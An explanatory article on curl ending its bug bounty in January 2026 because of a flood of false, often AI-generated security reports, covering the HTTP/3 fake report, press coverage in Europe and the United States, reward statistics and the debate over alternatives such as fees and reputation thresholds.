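# How open-source developers and the press reacted when curl ended its bug bounty over AI slop

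## What curl decided in January 2026, and why

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and libcurl is the library of code that lets other programs do the same. Both are open source: anyone may read the code, use it and propose changes to it. In January 2026 the people who run the project announced that they would stop paying outsiders for reports of security flaws, as they had done since 2019. False reports had swamped them over the preceding year. Many were AI slop, meaning AI-generated text or code that someone submits without enough checking, and that looks competent but is wrong or useless. The team hoped that fewer people would send such reports once there was no money to win. The press in Europe and the United States picked up the story at once, and developers on other projects soon cited curl in their own arguments about AI-generated contributions.

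Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, founded curl and still leads its development. The project goes back to November 1996 and has grown from 100 lines of code to 180,000, with some 1,400 authors and one full-time employee, according to his talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026). No company owns it. In *The pressure*, Stenberg put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in devices such as phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles. He has worked on curl full time since 2019. The other maintainers (the people who decide what enters an open-source project and keep it working, often unpaid) mostly have less time to give. Stenberg and six other maintainers make up the security team, and all seven have long experience of the code, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*.

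### How security reports and bounties work

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, and it can be hard to tell from an ordinary bug. In March 2022 someone reported that if a server broke off a certain kind of connection mid-message, curl would keep checking the dead connection in a tight loop, wasting processor time until some limit stopped it. The reporter considered this a vulnerability, but Stenberg considered it only a "terribly annoying bug", since any server can already keep a transfer hanging forever. The reporter disagreed, and the team fixed it as a bug.

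A security report is a claim, sent to a project, that its code contains a vulnerability. Reports are sent privately so that attackers do not learn of a real flaw before a fix exists. Until the end of January 2026, curl took these reports through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. The team then triages each report, which means reading it, testing its claim and deciding what to do with it. Under curl's disclosure policy, someone on the team first acknowledges the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the claim or rejects it with an explanation. Investigating a report that deserves to be taken seriously means reading protocol specifications and code, building test versions of the program and questioning the reporter. If the flaw is real, the team must also decide how severe it is, fix it and write an advisory for users.

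Code changes reach curl separately from security reports, as pull requests that maintainers review and accept or refuse. curl runs about 200 automated checks on each pull request, and Stenberg sees no need for a person to spend time on one before it passes them. He gave this as the reason AI slop had not yet become a problem in curl's pull requests. A security report is an argument in prose that no test suite can check, so someone who knows the code has to read it.

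A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Stenberg announced curl's bounty in *the curl hackerone bug bounty* (22 April 2019), with rewards of up to 2,000 dollars. From 2021 the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from companies, set and paid the rewards. They later ranged from 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw to 10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk for the news site LWN. In 2025 a medium-severity flaw typically earned 2,500 dollars. The first person to report a flaw in a released version could claim a reward, but only after the team had confirmed, fixed and disclosed the flaw. The security team alone decided which reports qualified, and its decisions could not be appealed.

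The curl project did not pay for those later rewards. It received 20% of the fund's money for each bounty, so ending the programme would save it time but no money. People who sent false reports also risked little. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but that user can open a new account.

### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user named evilginx submitted a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, marked high severity. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it sends several streams of data side by side over one connection. According to evilginx, a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory by sending it a loop of dependencies, in which stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 depended on stream 3. An attacker could then crash curl, evilginx said, or possibly run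 code on the victim's machine.

The submission had most of what a careful researcher would include. It contained a patch to turn an existing Python library into the hostile server, a script to run it, and instructions for launching the attack. It also included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, showing curl crashing inside a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. One of the processor's registers held the code for the letter A eight times over, and the script had supposedly just sent curl long runs of that letter. Security specialists know this pattern as a sign that an attacker has overwritten memory. evilginx also supplied a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

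As Stenberg explained in his slides, the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. A suspicious reader could find hints. A comment in the script gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop beneath it opens 50. The patch's version identifiers, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, are oddly neat for codes that normally look random. But the missing function's name begins with ngtcp2, which is a real library that curl uses for HTTP/3. To confirm that the function does not exist, the reader has to search that library as well as curl's own code, and then perhaps older versions of both.

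Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, explained that such reports can work because a patch to imaginary code makes the attack impossible to reproduce and therefore slow to disprove. When the project objects, the sender can point to some other version of the software. Sintonen thought that other organisations had paid the same account for similar reports because a bounty costs less than an expert's time. The curl team had the expertise and closed the report as not applicable. A chatbot would have needed only seconds to write the report, but Stenberg told his audience that he had "wasted far too much time" on it, according to Brockmeier.

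### From complaints to a decision

Stenberg had expected this for more than a year. He first complained publicly in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By then the bounty had drawn 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but they had never bothered him much because bad reports used to be easy to spot.

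A report from the morning of 28 December 2023 worried Stenberg. A user with a decent reputation score had described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times, found nothing, and asked where the overflow was. He kept asking questions, got a string of made-up answers that he suspected came from an LLM, and closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that "the better the crap, the longer time and the more energy" it takes.

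Five and a half years into the bug bounty, Stenberg still called it an undisputed success in *curl bug-bounty stats*, and wrote that the team got rid of most rubbish within a few minutes.

In May 2025, two days after the date on the HTTP/3 report, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Stenberg announced two rules. Everyone reporting a flaw in curl through HackerOne now had to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission, and the team would instantly ban anyone who sent what it deemed AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," Stenberg wrote, comparing the reports to the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock websites offline. He added that the team had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

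curl paired the bans with public ridicule. Daniel Stenberg, under his username bagder, kept a list called *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 21 entries in July 2025 and 36 by late November. curl also added a warning to its contact file for researchers, which Solar Designer quoted in *Vulnerability management and Open Source* (2026): "We will ban you and ridicule you in public".

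These measures did little. Brockmeier reported that people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it, and that a banned user could return the next day under a new name. Ridicule deterred some people, but not enough, and Stenberg knew it could hurt. In his weekly email of 16 January 2026, he described a long exchange with someone who accused him of ruining their professional life by exposing a silly report. He thought the accusation was exaggerated, since the person was known only by an alias, and he continued to defend the practice, but he acknowledged that the person might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

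The curl team had considered dropping the reward the previous summer. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of the submissions so far in 2025 were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine, and he asked whether the reward had to go. On 14 July the team more or less agreed to hold off and watch for a few months, Stenberg reported in the mailing-list thread *rethink the bug-bounty?* (2025).

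By August, Stenberg planned to leave HackerOne, then stop paying bounties if that did not help enough, and then perhaps demand a contract or a deposit from reporters. He suspected that ending the payments would not change much. Patrick Monnerat, a curl contributor, replied in *A future off HackerOne?* (2025) with a milder proposal to consider reports only from accounts with a reputation score that casual users could not reach. Stenberg answered on curl's mailing list (2025) that HackerOne did not allow curl to set such a threshold and did not seem very willing to work on the problem.

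HackerOne submissions to curl rose from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 2 January 2026. On 20 December 2025, he wrote that twelve had arrived in one week of December and that the team had confirmed none of them. Nine more came the following week, and one was real. His email of 27 December mentions a 736-line report that could have been 20 lines long. In mid-January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

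### What the team decided

On 14 January 2026 Stenberg opened a pull request to remove the bounty from curl's documentation. The proposed text blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Journalists found the proposal before he had explained it, and Stenberg complained in his weekly email of 23 January that they were asking questions he had planned to answer himself. He published his explanation, the blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on 26 January. The programme ended on 31 January.

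Since then curl has paid nothing for security reports of any severity, and the new text also ruled out helping researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else. The team asked people to stop using HackerOne and to report by email or through a private channel on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. It would continue to ban and ridicule people for bad reports. Stenberg explained that curl did not need HackerOne without a bounty, and that leaving would make the change more visible. He expected the best researchers to keep reporting flaws, and he left open the possibility of changing course again. After a month away, curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).

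Stenberg gave three reasons. One was AI slop. Another was that reports without obvious signs of AI had also become worse, which he presumed was because AI had misled those reporters too and they hid it better. The third was bad faith. He had "started to get the feeling" that many reporters would twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argue for it at great length, yet rarely help to write a fix or improve curl in any other way.

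That last point is an impression, not a count, but the bounty's terms make it plausible. A critical flaw paid up to twenty times as much as a minor one, so reporters had a strong reason to exaggerate even before chatbots existed. No flaw confirmed in the programme's first five and a half years was rated critical. The point also helps explain why curl ended the bounty. A ban on AI, even if the team could enforce it, would not stop people from exaggerating. Removing the reward at least takes away a motive they share with people who paste in chatbot output.

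Stenberg did not object to AI as such. In *A curl 2025 review* (2025), he wrote that slop "exploded" that year, but also that the team fixed several hundred bugs thanks to AI-powered code analysers, mainly those from the companies ZeroPath and Aisle Research. He thought such tools still needed a knowledgeable person to filter their findings.

### The confirmed rate, and what it means in hours

The bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. The team ended it mainly because the confirmed rate, the share of security reports that describe a real vulnerability, fell. Stenberg put the rate above 15% in earlier years and below 5% from the start of 2025. The earlier figure is a long-run average that fits the 64 of 415 reports confirmed by January 2024, though the rate was nearer 13% (17 of 129) in the two years up to spring 2022.

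A team must read about seven reports, on average, to find one real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid, and twenty when 5% are.

To turn reports into hours one needs a time per report, and Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, offered a range in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* in March 2026. Robinson spoke of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, with open-source projects in general in mind. Applied to curl, the result is an illustration and not a measurement:

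| Confirmed rate | Reports per real vulnerability | At 2 hours each | At 8 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | about 7 | 14 hours | 56 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 40 hours | 160 hours |

Robinson's range is at least believable for curl. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four team members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Over the 181 reports of 2025, Robinson's range gives 362 to 1,448 hours, and the upper end is most of a full-time job for a year.

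The table probably overstates the older workload, since the team used to dismiss most bad reports in minutes. If so, the workload grew more steeply than the table suggests, because both the share of false reports and the time needed to recognize each one went up. The confirmed rate, however, understates how useful the reports were. In the bounty's first five and a half years, another 19% pointed to ordinary bugs, which the team also wanted to fix.

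Fake reports also burdened the team unevenly. Stenberg could spend three hours on one and still have most of his week left, but he guessed that some of his colleagues had only three hours a week for curl.

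## How the news was reported in Europe and the United States

Stenberg opened a public pull request on 14 January and announced it on the social network Mastodon. In his weekly email of 16 January, he wrote that the bounty should close by the end of the month and that he would say more later. He explained that the aim was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". Viktor Petersson also wrote about the proposal on LinkedIn, and the press then reported on it.

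The British technology site The Register ran the story on 21 January, and the American site Ars Technica followed on 22 January. It's FOSS published *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) a day later, which noted that many outlets already had the news and told the curl team to hurry up with a proper announcement. Stenberg (2026) gave his full explanation in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on the morning of 26 January and sent the link to curl's mailing list three minutes later. The pull request had been open for almost two weeks by then.

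Stenberg's post listed eleven articles about the decision, in English, German, Italian and Polish. Eight of the headlines mentioned AI, including one on the German site Golem that used the term "KI-Schrott" (AI junk). Only The Register's headline also mentioned the incentive.

It is a little odd that journalists blamed AI slop, because the proposed text, which Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* quoted at length, blamed the bounty's incentives and did not mention AI. But journalists had been hearing from Stenberg about AI slop for two years. *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (The New Stack, 2025) reported that his LinkedIn complaint of May 2025 drew more than 250 comments and 600 reposts. Journalists therefore already had AI slop in mind as the explanation, and Stenberg confirmed it when they asked.

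### What the European outlets found out

The Swedish electronics industry site Elektroniktidningen interviewed Stenberg for *cURL removes bug bounties*, which reported that the bounty had paid a total of 101,020 dollars for 87 reports. Stenberg said the team spent far too much time on findings that were "not real, exaggerated, or misunderstood", a complaint that covers more than AI fabrications. He also said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl.

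The Swedish reporter then asked Joshua Rogers, a researcher who had sent curl a long list of bugs found with AI tools, how many of the 87 flaws would have gone undiscovered without the bounty payments. Rogers welcomed the decision to end the bounty.

In Germany, heise online's *curl* was the most careful about whether the change was final. Stenberg told its reporter that the change was "technically" still a proposal and that its wording and timing might shift, but that it would happen. He also confirmed that it had to do with AI slop. The article also reported an exchange on Mastodon in which a user doubted that the change would stop the slop. Stenberg replied that nothing could stop it, but that removing a strong incentive might slow it down.

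heise online did go wrong on one practical point. It suggested that researchers might be put off from writing to curl's security address, because curl's website asked for long involvement in the project. That condition makes sense for the people who receive the reports, but not for those who send them. Stenberg's post of 26 January invited anyone with a suspected flaw to write to the address.

The British site The Stack interviewed Stenberg and Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne. Prins thought curl had options short of ending the bounty, though he conceded that open-source projects might find them harder to use. Few reporters seem to have asked HackerOne for its side. The New Stack had done so in May 2025, when another co-founder, Alex Rice, said the company allowed people to use AI to write reports but would treat invented vulnerabilities as spam. Rice also said that report quality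 was rising overall, the opposite of curl's experience.

ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, also British, relied mainly on the email of 16 January and gave much of its space to the person Stenberg had publicly ridiculed. ITPro wrote that Stenberg apparently saw naming and shaming as the only option. But in the email he called it "one of the better ways" to get the message through and added that he needed to show restraint, which ITPro left out.

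### What the American outlets found out

Dan Goodin of Ars Technica wrote the fullest American account, *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties* (Goodin, 2026). He reported complaints from curl's users that the project was treating a symptom, and their worry that curl would lose an important means of keeping the program secure. Stenberg largely agreed but saw little choice. He said a small project could not change how other people used their "slop machines" and had to protect its survival and its "intact mental health", a phrase that went into the headline.

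Goodin also reported that Stenberg had praised Rogers the previous September for a list that had led to 22 fixes by then. Stenberg credited "a clever person using a powerful tool". He thought most of the worst reports came from people who asked a chatbot and didn't understand or care much about the answer.

Goodin was less exact than heise online about timing, calling the end of the bounty official while the pull request was still open. Goodin also appears to have misattributed a quotation, reporting that Stenberg warned in May 2025 that AI slop "won't stop at curl but only starts there". The New Stack had printed the same sentence that month as a comment by Tobias Heldt, co-founder of the security company XOR. Heldt is more likely to have written it, since The New Stack was reporting on the LinkedIn discussion at the time and quoted several of Heldt's other remarks.

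BleepingComputer, an American security news site, brought the email of 16 January to a wider audience, and TechRadar based its article on that account. Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* was closer to a comment piece. It described the reports on Stenberg's public list of slop as word salad. The list is good evidence of what slop looks like, but not of how common it was, because Stenberg chose the entries for being slop.

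European and American reporters told much the same story. They drew on the same few texts by Stenberg and mostly sympathized with the curl team. Three European headlines on Stenberg's list left AI out and every American one included it, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion, and two of the three articles, in Elektroniktidningen and heise online, mentioned AI within a sentence or two. If the coverage differed, it was in whether reporters questioned Stenberg themselves. Elektroniktidningen, heise online, The Stack and Goodin all got new answers from him, while Hackaday in the United States and ITPro in Britain relied on what he had already published.

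### The seven reports in sixteen hours

Nearly every article repeated the statement in Stenberg's email that curl had received seven reports within sixteen hours, some describing real bugs but none a vulnerability. ITPro and It's FOSS reported this accurately. TechRadar quoted the passage in full, but the summary at the top of its page referred to "fake and AI-generated" reports.

A guest post for Bugcrowd, which competes with HackerOne, got more of the detail wrong. In it, a hacker writing as AMR described the seven reports as part of a flood of garbage and did not mention the real bugs. AMR also wrote that curl had received twenty submissions in the first 21 days of the year, none of which contained a vulnerability. Stenberg had counted those twenty by 16 January, and his "none" referred only to the seven.

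The difference matters to the story's argument. A report that wrongly calls a real bug a vulnerability takes up the team's time, but it also improves curl. It may come from an honest mistake or from someone hoping for a reward, but it is not a hallucination.

### Where the 86,000 dollars came from

AMR gave the bounty's final result as 86,000 dollars paid for 78 vulnerabilities over six years. The American analyst firm RedMonk gave the same amount and period. These figures are lower than the final totals.

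The lower figures were correct in May 2025. When someone on LinkedIn suggested that curl drop the bounty and hire full-time staff instead, Stenberg replied that it had paid 86,000 dollars for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities and that no professional could come close to that price. The New Stack printed his reply. A few weeks earlier, posting as bagder, he had given the same count in a set of statistics "six years in". The bounty was nearly seven years old by the end of January 2026. AMR also quotes the line about professionals, so its figures very probably come from the LinkedIn exchange.

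Put in order, the published totals do not conflict:

| Date | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Rewards paid | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 64 | $70,000 | The New Stack, citing Stenberg |
| October 2024 | 73 | $84,260 | Stenberg |
| May 2025 | 78 | $86,000 | The New Stack, quoting Stenberg |
| July 2025 | 81 | over $90,000 | Stenberg |
| January 2026 | 87 | $101,020 | Elektroniktidningen |

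The outdated totals leave out nine vulnerabilities and about $15,000. The team confirmed those nine vulnerabilities during the months when AI slop was at its worst.

The Stack found a much lower number on curl's HackerOne profile page, which showed $16,300 in rewards and 82 resolved reports since April 2019. The number was probably lower because the page did not count payments from the Internet Bug Bounty.

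### Whether AI was the whole cause

Stenberg's explanation of 26 January cited bad human reporters and bad faith as well as AI slop. Journalists who wrote earlier could not have read it, but the email of 16 January already contained the words "AI generated or not". ITPro quoted the sentence just before those words but left them out, and wrote that the aim was to reduce the number of AI-generated reports. Stenberg had already complained in January 2024 that rewards attract "luck seekers" who search the code for suspicious patterns and send in whatever they find.

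It is hard to say what share of the reports was AI slop. In his statistics from spring 2025, Stenberg counted 520 reports since the start of the bounty. Of these, 78 were vulnerabilities, 104 were other bugs, 11 were labelled "AI slop" and the remaining 327 were invalid in some other way. Many of those 327 dated from before chatbots were in common use, so the count understates the trouble that AI was causing by 2025. In his slides for a talk on 1 February 2026 at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg put the share at 30 to 70%, well above the fifth he had estimated in July 2025, but warned that the exact rate is hard to assess.

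Part of the uncertainty is over what counts as AI slop. In July, Stenberg had also written about human slop, which differed from the AI kind only in that the team could not immediately tell that an AI had made it, though it often suspected so. At FOSDEM, he summed up his complaint on a slide as "Not really about AI, but the abuse". In LWN's report, Brockmeier headed that part of the talk "The problem is humans". Stenberg told the audience that AI made bad reports easy to produce and that marketing persuaded people that the tools worked.

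The eight headlines were therefore more incomplete than wrong. AI was what had changed, and Stenberg put it first among his reasons. But someone who read only the headlines would not have learned that people were also exaggerating real findings for money.

Many articles also presented curl as one of many projects receiving slop. Elektroniktidningen wrote that other projects were caught in the same pandemic, and Neowin named the Python Software Foundation, React and Apache Airflow. Stenberg's post complicates this account with data that the earlier articles could not have included. HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties through its platform. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to programmes such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, all widely used by web developers, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.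 Other projects were also receiving slop, and several had told Stenberg so, but curl was an unusually bad case and he did not know why.

### How curl became a standard example

RedMonk opened an article, last edited on 7 February, with three decisions from January that it took as a sign that AI was breaking an unwritten agreement between maintainers and contributors. Ghostty, a terminal program, had threatened to ban people who submitted bad AI-generated code. tldraw, a drawing tool, had decided to close all pull requests from outsiders, and curl had ended its bounty. Producing a bad contribution used to take enough effort to keep most unserious people away, but now it took almost none.

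The comparison is fair in that a stranger could create hours of checking for any of the three projects in a few minutes. But Ghostty and tldraw were reacting to pull requests, which they did not pay for and which were not yet a problem at curl. curl also kept accepting code and security reports from anyone.

GitHub also discussed the troubles of curl and other projects on its blog on 12 February, in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (Wolf, 2026). The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where new university students arrived every September and had to learn the customs. In 1993 commercial internet providers began to bring in newcomers all year round, so September never ended. Wolf wrote that open source now faced something similar, with the volume of contributions as the main difficulty.

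On 10 March, Axios, which writes for a general audience, used curl as its example of a project that had shut down its bug bounty. The article quoted Christopher Robinson's estimate that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some projects now got hundreds at once.

Parts of the January coverage were out of date by then because curl was back on HackerOne. The Stack had reported that the bounty was no longer on that platform, and AMR had reported that all security reports would go through GitHub. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake on 25 February. Axios had mentioned only that the bounty had ended, which was still true.

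## The dispute over whether removing the money would help

According to Goodin's article for Ars Technica, some curl users objected that ending the bounty treated a symptom and would deprive curl of a way to find real flaws. Stenberg answered that a small team could not change how other people used AI, and that the reward was one of the few things the team did control.

Whether that reply is good enough depends on who had been reporting for the money, and who would keep reporting without it.

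### What people who look for flaws thought

Joshua Rogers, who had sent curl the AI-assisted list of bugs that Stenberg praised in September 2025, told Elektroniktidningen that he "would have pulled the plug long ago". He expected curl to lose little. In his view, the real incentive for finding a flaw in curl is fame, and even the top reward of 10,000 dollars is not much to someone who can find a critical flaw.

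His other reason was that a reward that buys lunch in Sweden can be a lot of money elsewhere, while a report has the same value to curl wherever its author lives. Rogers had written more bluntly in *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories* (2025) that bounties encourage low-quality reports from people for whom 500 dollars is months of pay. He valued his own time at nearly 1,000 dollars a day.

Rogers had also handled Opera Software's bug bounty for two years. He recalled a Bugcrowd employee telling a client that a report was completely wrong but that the sender should get a reward anyway, as encouragement to try harder. Payments like that, which curl can't control, give people a reason to send junk, so the users who spoke of a symptom had a point.

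Rogers's own dealings with curl fit his argument. He and the maintainers agreed that a flaw he had found was very unlikely to pose a real risk. They fixed it and published the report, and his reward was publicity. He called curl's bounty "by far the best to deal with". But Rogers values a day of his time at nearly a thousand dollars, so he can afford to work for publicity. A skilled researcher in a poor country may not be able to, and the bounty that drew junk reports from such countries could also pay for honest work there.

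AMR, the hacker who wrote the guest post for Bugcrowd, cited Rogers as the model of responsible AI use but regretted the end of the bounty, which Rogers welcomed. AMR blamed lazy people rather than AI, and described the senders of slop as gamblers. AMR worried most that skilled researchers would now look elsewhere, and that flaws in curl would pile up until they were found by criminals, who can profit from flaws without a bounty. That could happen, but AMR didn't estimate how many researchers would leave.

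The post ends with an advertisement for Bugcrowd's triage service. Rogers had a poor experience with that service in September 2025, when he reported a flaw in a program published by Opera. The flaw let any user take over every server the program managed. The Bugcrowd employee who handled the report said the flaw could not be reproduced and asked for a video. Rogers suspected nobody had tried to install the program, which is hard to set up. He contacted the program's developer, who fixed the flaw.

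HackerOne also makes its money from bounties, though it hosted curl for free, so Michiel Prins had a commercial reason to argue in The Stack that curl had other options. In May HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that the rise in AI-generated submissions was no strong reason to refuse them, because hackers were using AI to find more flaws. The Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026), which quoted her, also reported that submissions to one bounty company rose by 76% in the year to March, while the share of valid ones held steady at 25%. A company with paid staff to sort the reports may welcome 76% more valid ones, but the equal rise in invalid reports would be harder to manage for the seven people who handle curl's reports, most of whom have other jobs.

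### A rough model of the incentive

In *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, a security researcher who writes as devansh described the reasoning of people who send AI slop reports. They can earn money and a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that looks good on a researcher's record. For them, sending a hundred reports of which 5% succeed is a better deal than carefully checking five.

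One can write this as a simple rule. A person submits a report when

p × (M + R) > E

where p is the chance that the team confirms the report, M is the money, R is what the credit is worth to that person in dollars, and E is the cost of the effort. curl paid 101,020 dollars for 87 vulnerabilities, so M averaged about 1,160 dollars. The table below is an illustration. The 15% and 5% are curl's confirmed rates before and after the start of 2025. The other chances, the hours and the value of 30 dollars for an hour of the reporter's time are guesses.

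| Kind of report | Cost of effort | Chance of success | Expected money | What the credit must be worth if curl pays nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four hours' work, earlier confirmed rate | $120 | 15% | $174 | $800 |
| Four hours' work, 2025 confirmed rate | $120 | 5% | $58 | $2,400 |
| Ten minutes with a chatbot | $5 | 5% | $58 | $100 |
| Ten minutes with a chatbot, worse odds | $5 | 1% | $12 | $500 |
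| Four hours' work by a skilled researcher | $120 | 50% | $580 | $240 |

Without AI, the fall in the success rate from 15% to 5% should have been enough to reduce the number of reports, because half a day's work would have been worth more than the expected reward. Once a chatbot cuts the effort to ten minutes, a report is worth sending for the money alone if it has a better than 1 in 230 chance of earning a bounty. If 500 dollars is two months' pay, as it might be for the people Rogers had in mind, an expected reward of 58 dollars is about a week's wages, though Rogers would earn that much in half an hour.

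Without the bounty, credit is the only reward left, and who stops reporting first depends on how often chatbot reports succeed. If they succeed 5% of the time, their senders need to value the credit at only $100 to continue, while the skilled researcher needs to value it at $240, so ending the bounty would drive away skilled researchers first. But 5% was the average for all reports, including good ones, so pasted chatbot output must have done worse. At 1%, the people sending slop would stop before the skilled researchers.

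Ending the payments works best if slop is almost always wrong and if good researchers care more about credit than bad ones do. Rogers clearly cares about credit, but AMR fears, in effect, that many other good researchers don't.

The rule also assumes that people know their chances. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that many of the reporters seemed to "genuinely" believe they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them. Such reporters overestimate their chances, or enjoy helping whatever the outcome, and may keep reporting without a reward. Stenberg therefore warned, half a year before the decision, that removing the money might not stop the flood of reports.

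### The comparison with Ruby, Node and Rails

According to HackerOne's figures, reports surged at curl but not at Ruby, Node and Rails. Money does not easily explain the difference, because those projects also paid bounties and their reporters could use the same chatbots. By the rule above, they should have seen the same surge. Stenberg still suspected that money was a big part of the explanation. Credit for finding a flaw in curl may be worth more because curl is so widely used, which would reconcile the model with the figures, but this is only a guess.

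Node.js's figures make the contrast less sharp. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) counted more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, while curl had averaged about 15 a month in 2025. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, later called all of the Node.js reports invalid and described a surge that had been under way for six months by February. HackerOne's comparison was therefore becoming outdated for Node.js when Stenberg published it on 26 January.

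Log4j, a widely used Java library for keeping logs, had a similar surge in reports. It received 32 in the seventeen months to November 2025 and then 17 in December alone, according to one of its maintainers, ppkarwasz (2026), in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*. Its bounty runs on a different platform, YesWeHack. The most likely explanation is that the surge reached curl early. Ruby and Rails may have been luckier, or it may reach them later than Log4j.

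### The alternatives to ending the bounty

Many people suggested charging a fee to submit a report and refunding it if the report turned out to be good. Commenters on Hackaday's article refined the idea. One proposed charging only for the first report or first few reports from a new account, so that the fee would fall on people who open new accounts to get around a ban.

On paper, a fee would filter reports better than ending the bounty. With the numbers in the table, a refundable fee of about 56 dollars would eliminate the profit on a chatbot report with a 5% chance of success. The skilled researcher would lose 28 dollars on average, compared with an expected reward of 580 dollars.

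In July 2025 Stenberg called a fee "rather hostile" for a project that aims to be as open as possible, and noted that neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. In January he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputed payments create work, and that a fee would keep some people from reporting real flaws. That last objection is serious, since 56 dollars is about a week's pay for someone who earns 500 dollars in two months. Even so, Stenberg wrote that curl might have to charge a fee later.

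A minimum reputation score costs reporters nothing. Monnerat proposed one for curl in August 2025 but left open whether HackerOne would let a project block reporters with low scores. In January 2026, Node.js began requiring reporters on HackerOne to have a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, the platform's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. Prins was therefore right that a project could do something short of ending payments.

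But newcomers do not have a score yet. Node.js at first let them send a limited number of reports, which also let banned users return with new accounts. On 19 February it stopped accepting newcomers' reports through HackerOne and told them to contact its security staff on the chat service Slack. Banned users can no longer return that way, but a first-time reporter who has found a real flaw now has to find the right person and start a conversation before anyone will read the report.

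curl had already tried bans and compulsory disclosure of AI use. New accounts got around the bans, and Stenberg added that for everyone who leaves "there are a thousand more". Disclosure has a further weakness besides the one that curl ran into, when reporters stopped admitting to AI use. It does not separate good reports from bad ones. Rogers would have had to tick the same box as someone who had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and only the honest tick it.

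AMR suggested demanding proof that is hard to fake. But the HTTP/3 report of May 2025 included an attack script and a detailed record of a crash that never happened, so the proof would have to be something the team can run, which takes time. Videos can be faked too. Bugcrowd had asked Rogers for one, and he remarked in his review of the year that he could stage whatever he liked on his own machine.

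In February, the security lead of Node.js made the most radical proposal, to handle security reports in public. According to the OpenJS Foundation, most of the reports described bugs that were worth fixing but were not vulnerabilities, and many were nearly identical. Anyone with a capable AI model could find the same bugs, so keeping them private protected little. Public handling would also let more people help with the fixes. The proposal kept a private route for the rare serious flaws that attackers could exploit if they read about them before there was a fix. The foundation called the idea controversial.

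### What other bounty programmes did in 2026

Log4j had a similar problem to curl's but did not end its bounty. It received 50 reports from December to February, more than twice the number of ordinary bug reports in the same months, and ppkarwasz thought that perhaps one in twenty raised even a minor legitimate issue. He cited curl's decision and wrote that it was "time to draw a line", but he did not threaten to close the bounty. Instead, he would spend at most 20% of his Log4j time on such reports. The maintainers would quickly sort them into serious and questionable, and the questionable ones might wait weeks or months. A report of a real flaw could therefore be delayed because it was badly written.

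Log4j's bug bounty offers rewards of up to 10,000 euros, which come from an outside programme, Sovereign Tech Resilience, according to YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j*. As with curl, closing the bounty would save the maintainers time but no money.

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March. It had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, gave a very different reason from curl's. It said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and the fund was supposed to support both finding and fixing. If curl had kept its bounty in January, it would have needed a new sponsor two months later.

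Node.js paused its bounty because it lost the funding, not because it was following curl's example. In *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project explained that the decision was not its own and that it had no independent budget for rewards. It still accepts reports and would consider paying again if someone provided the money.

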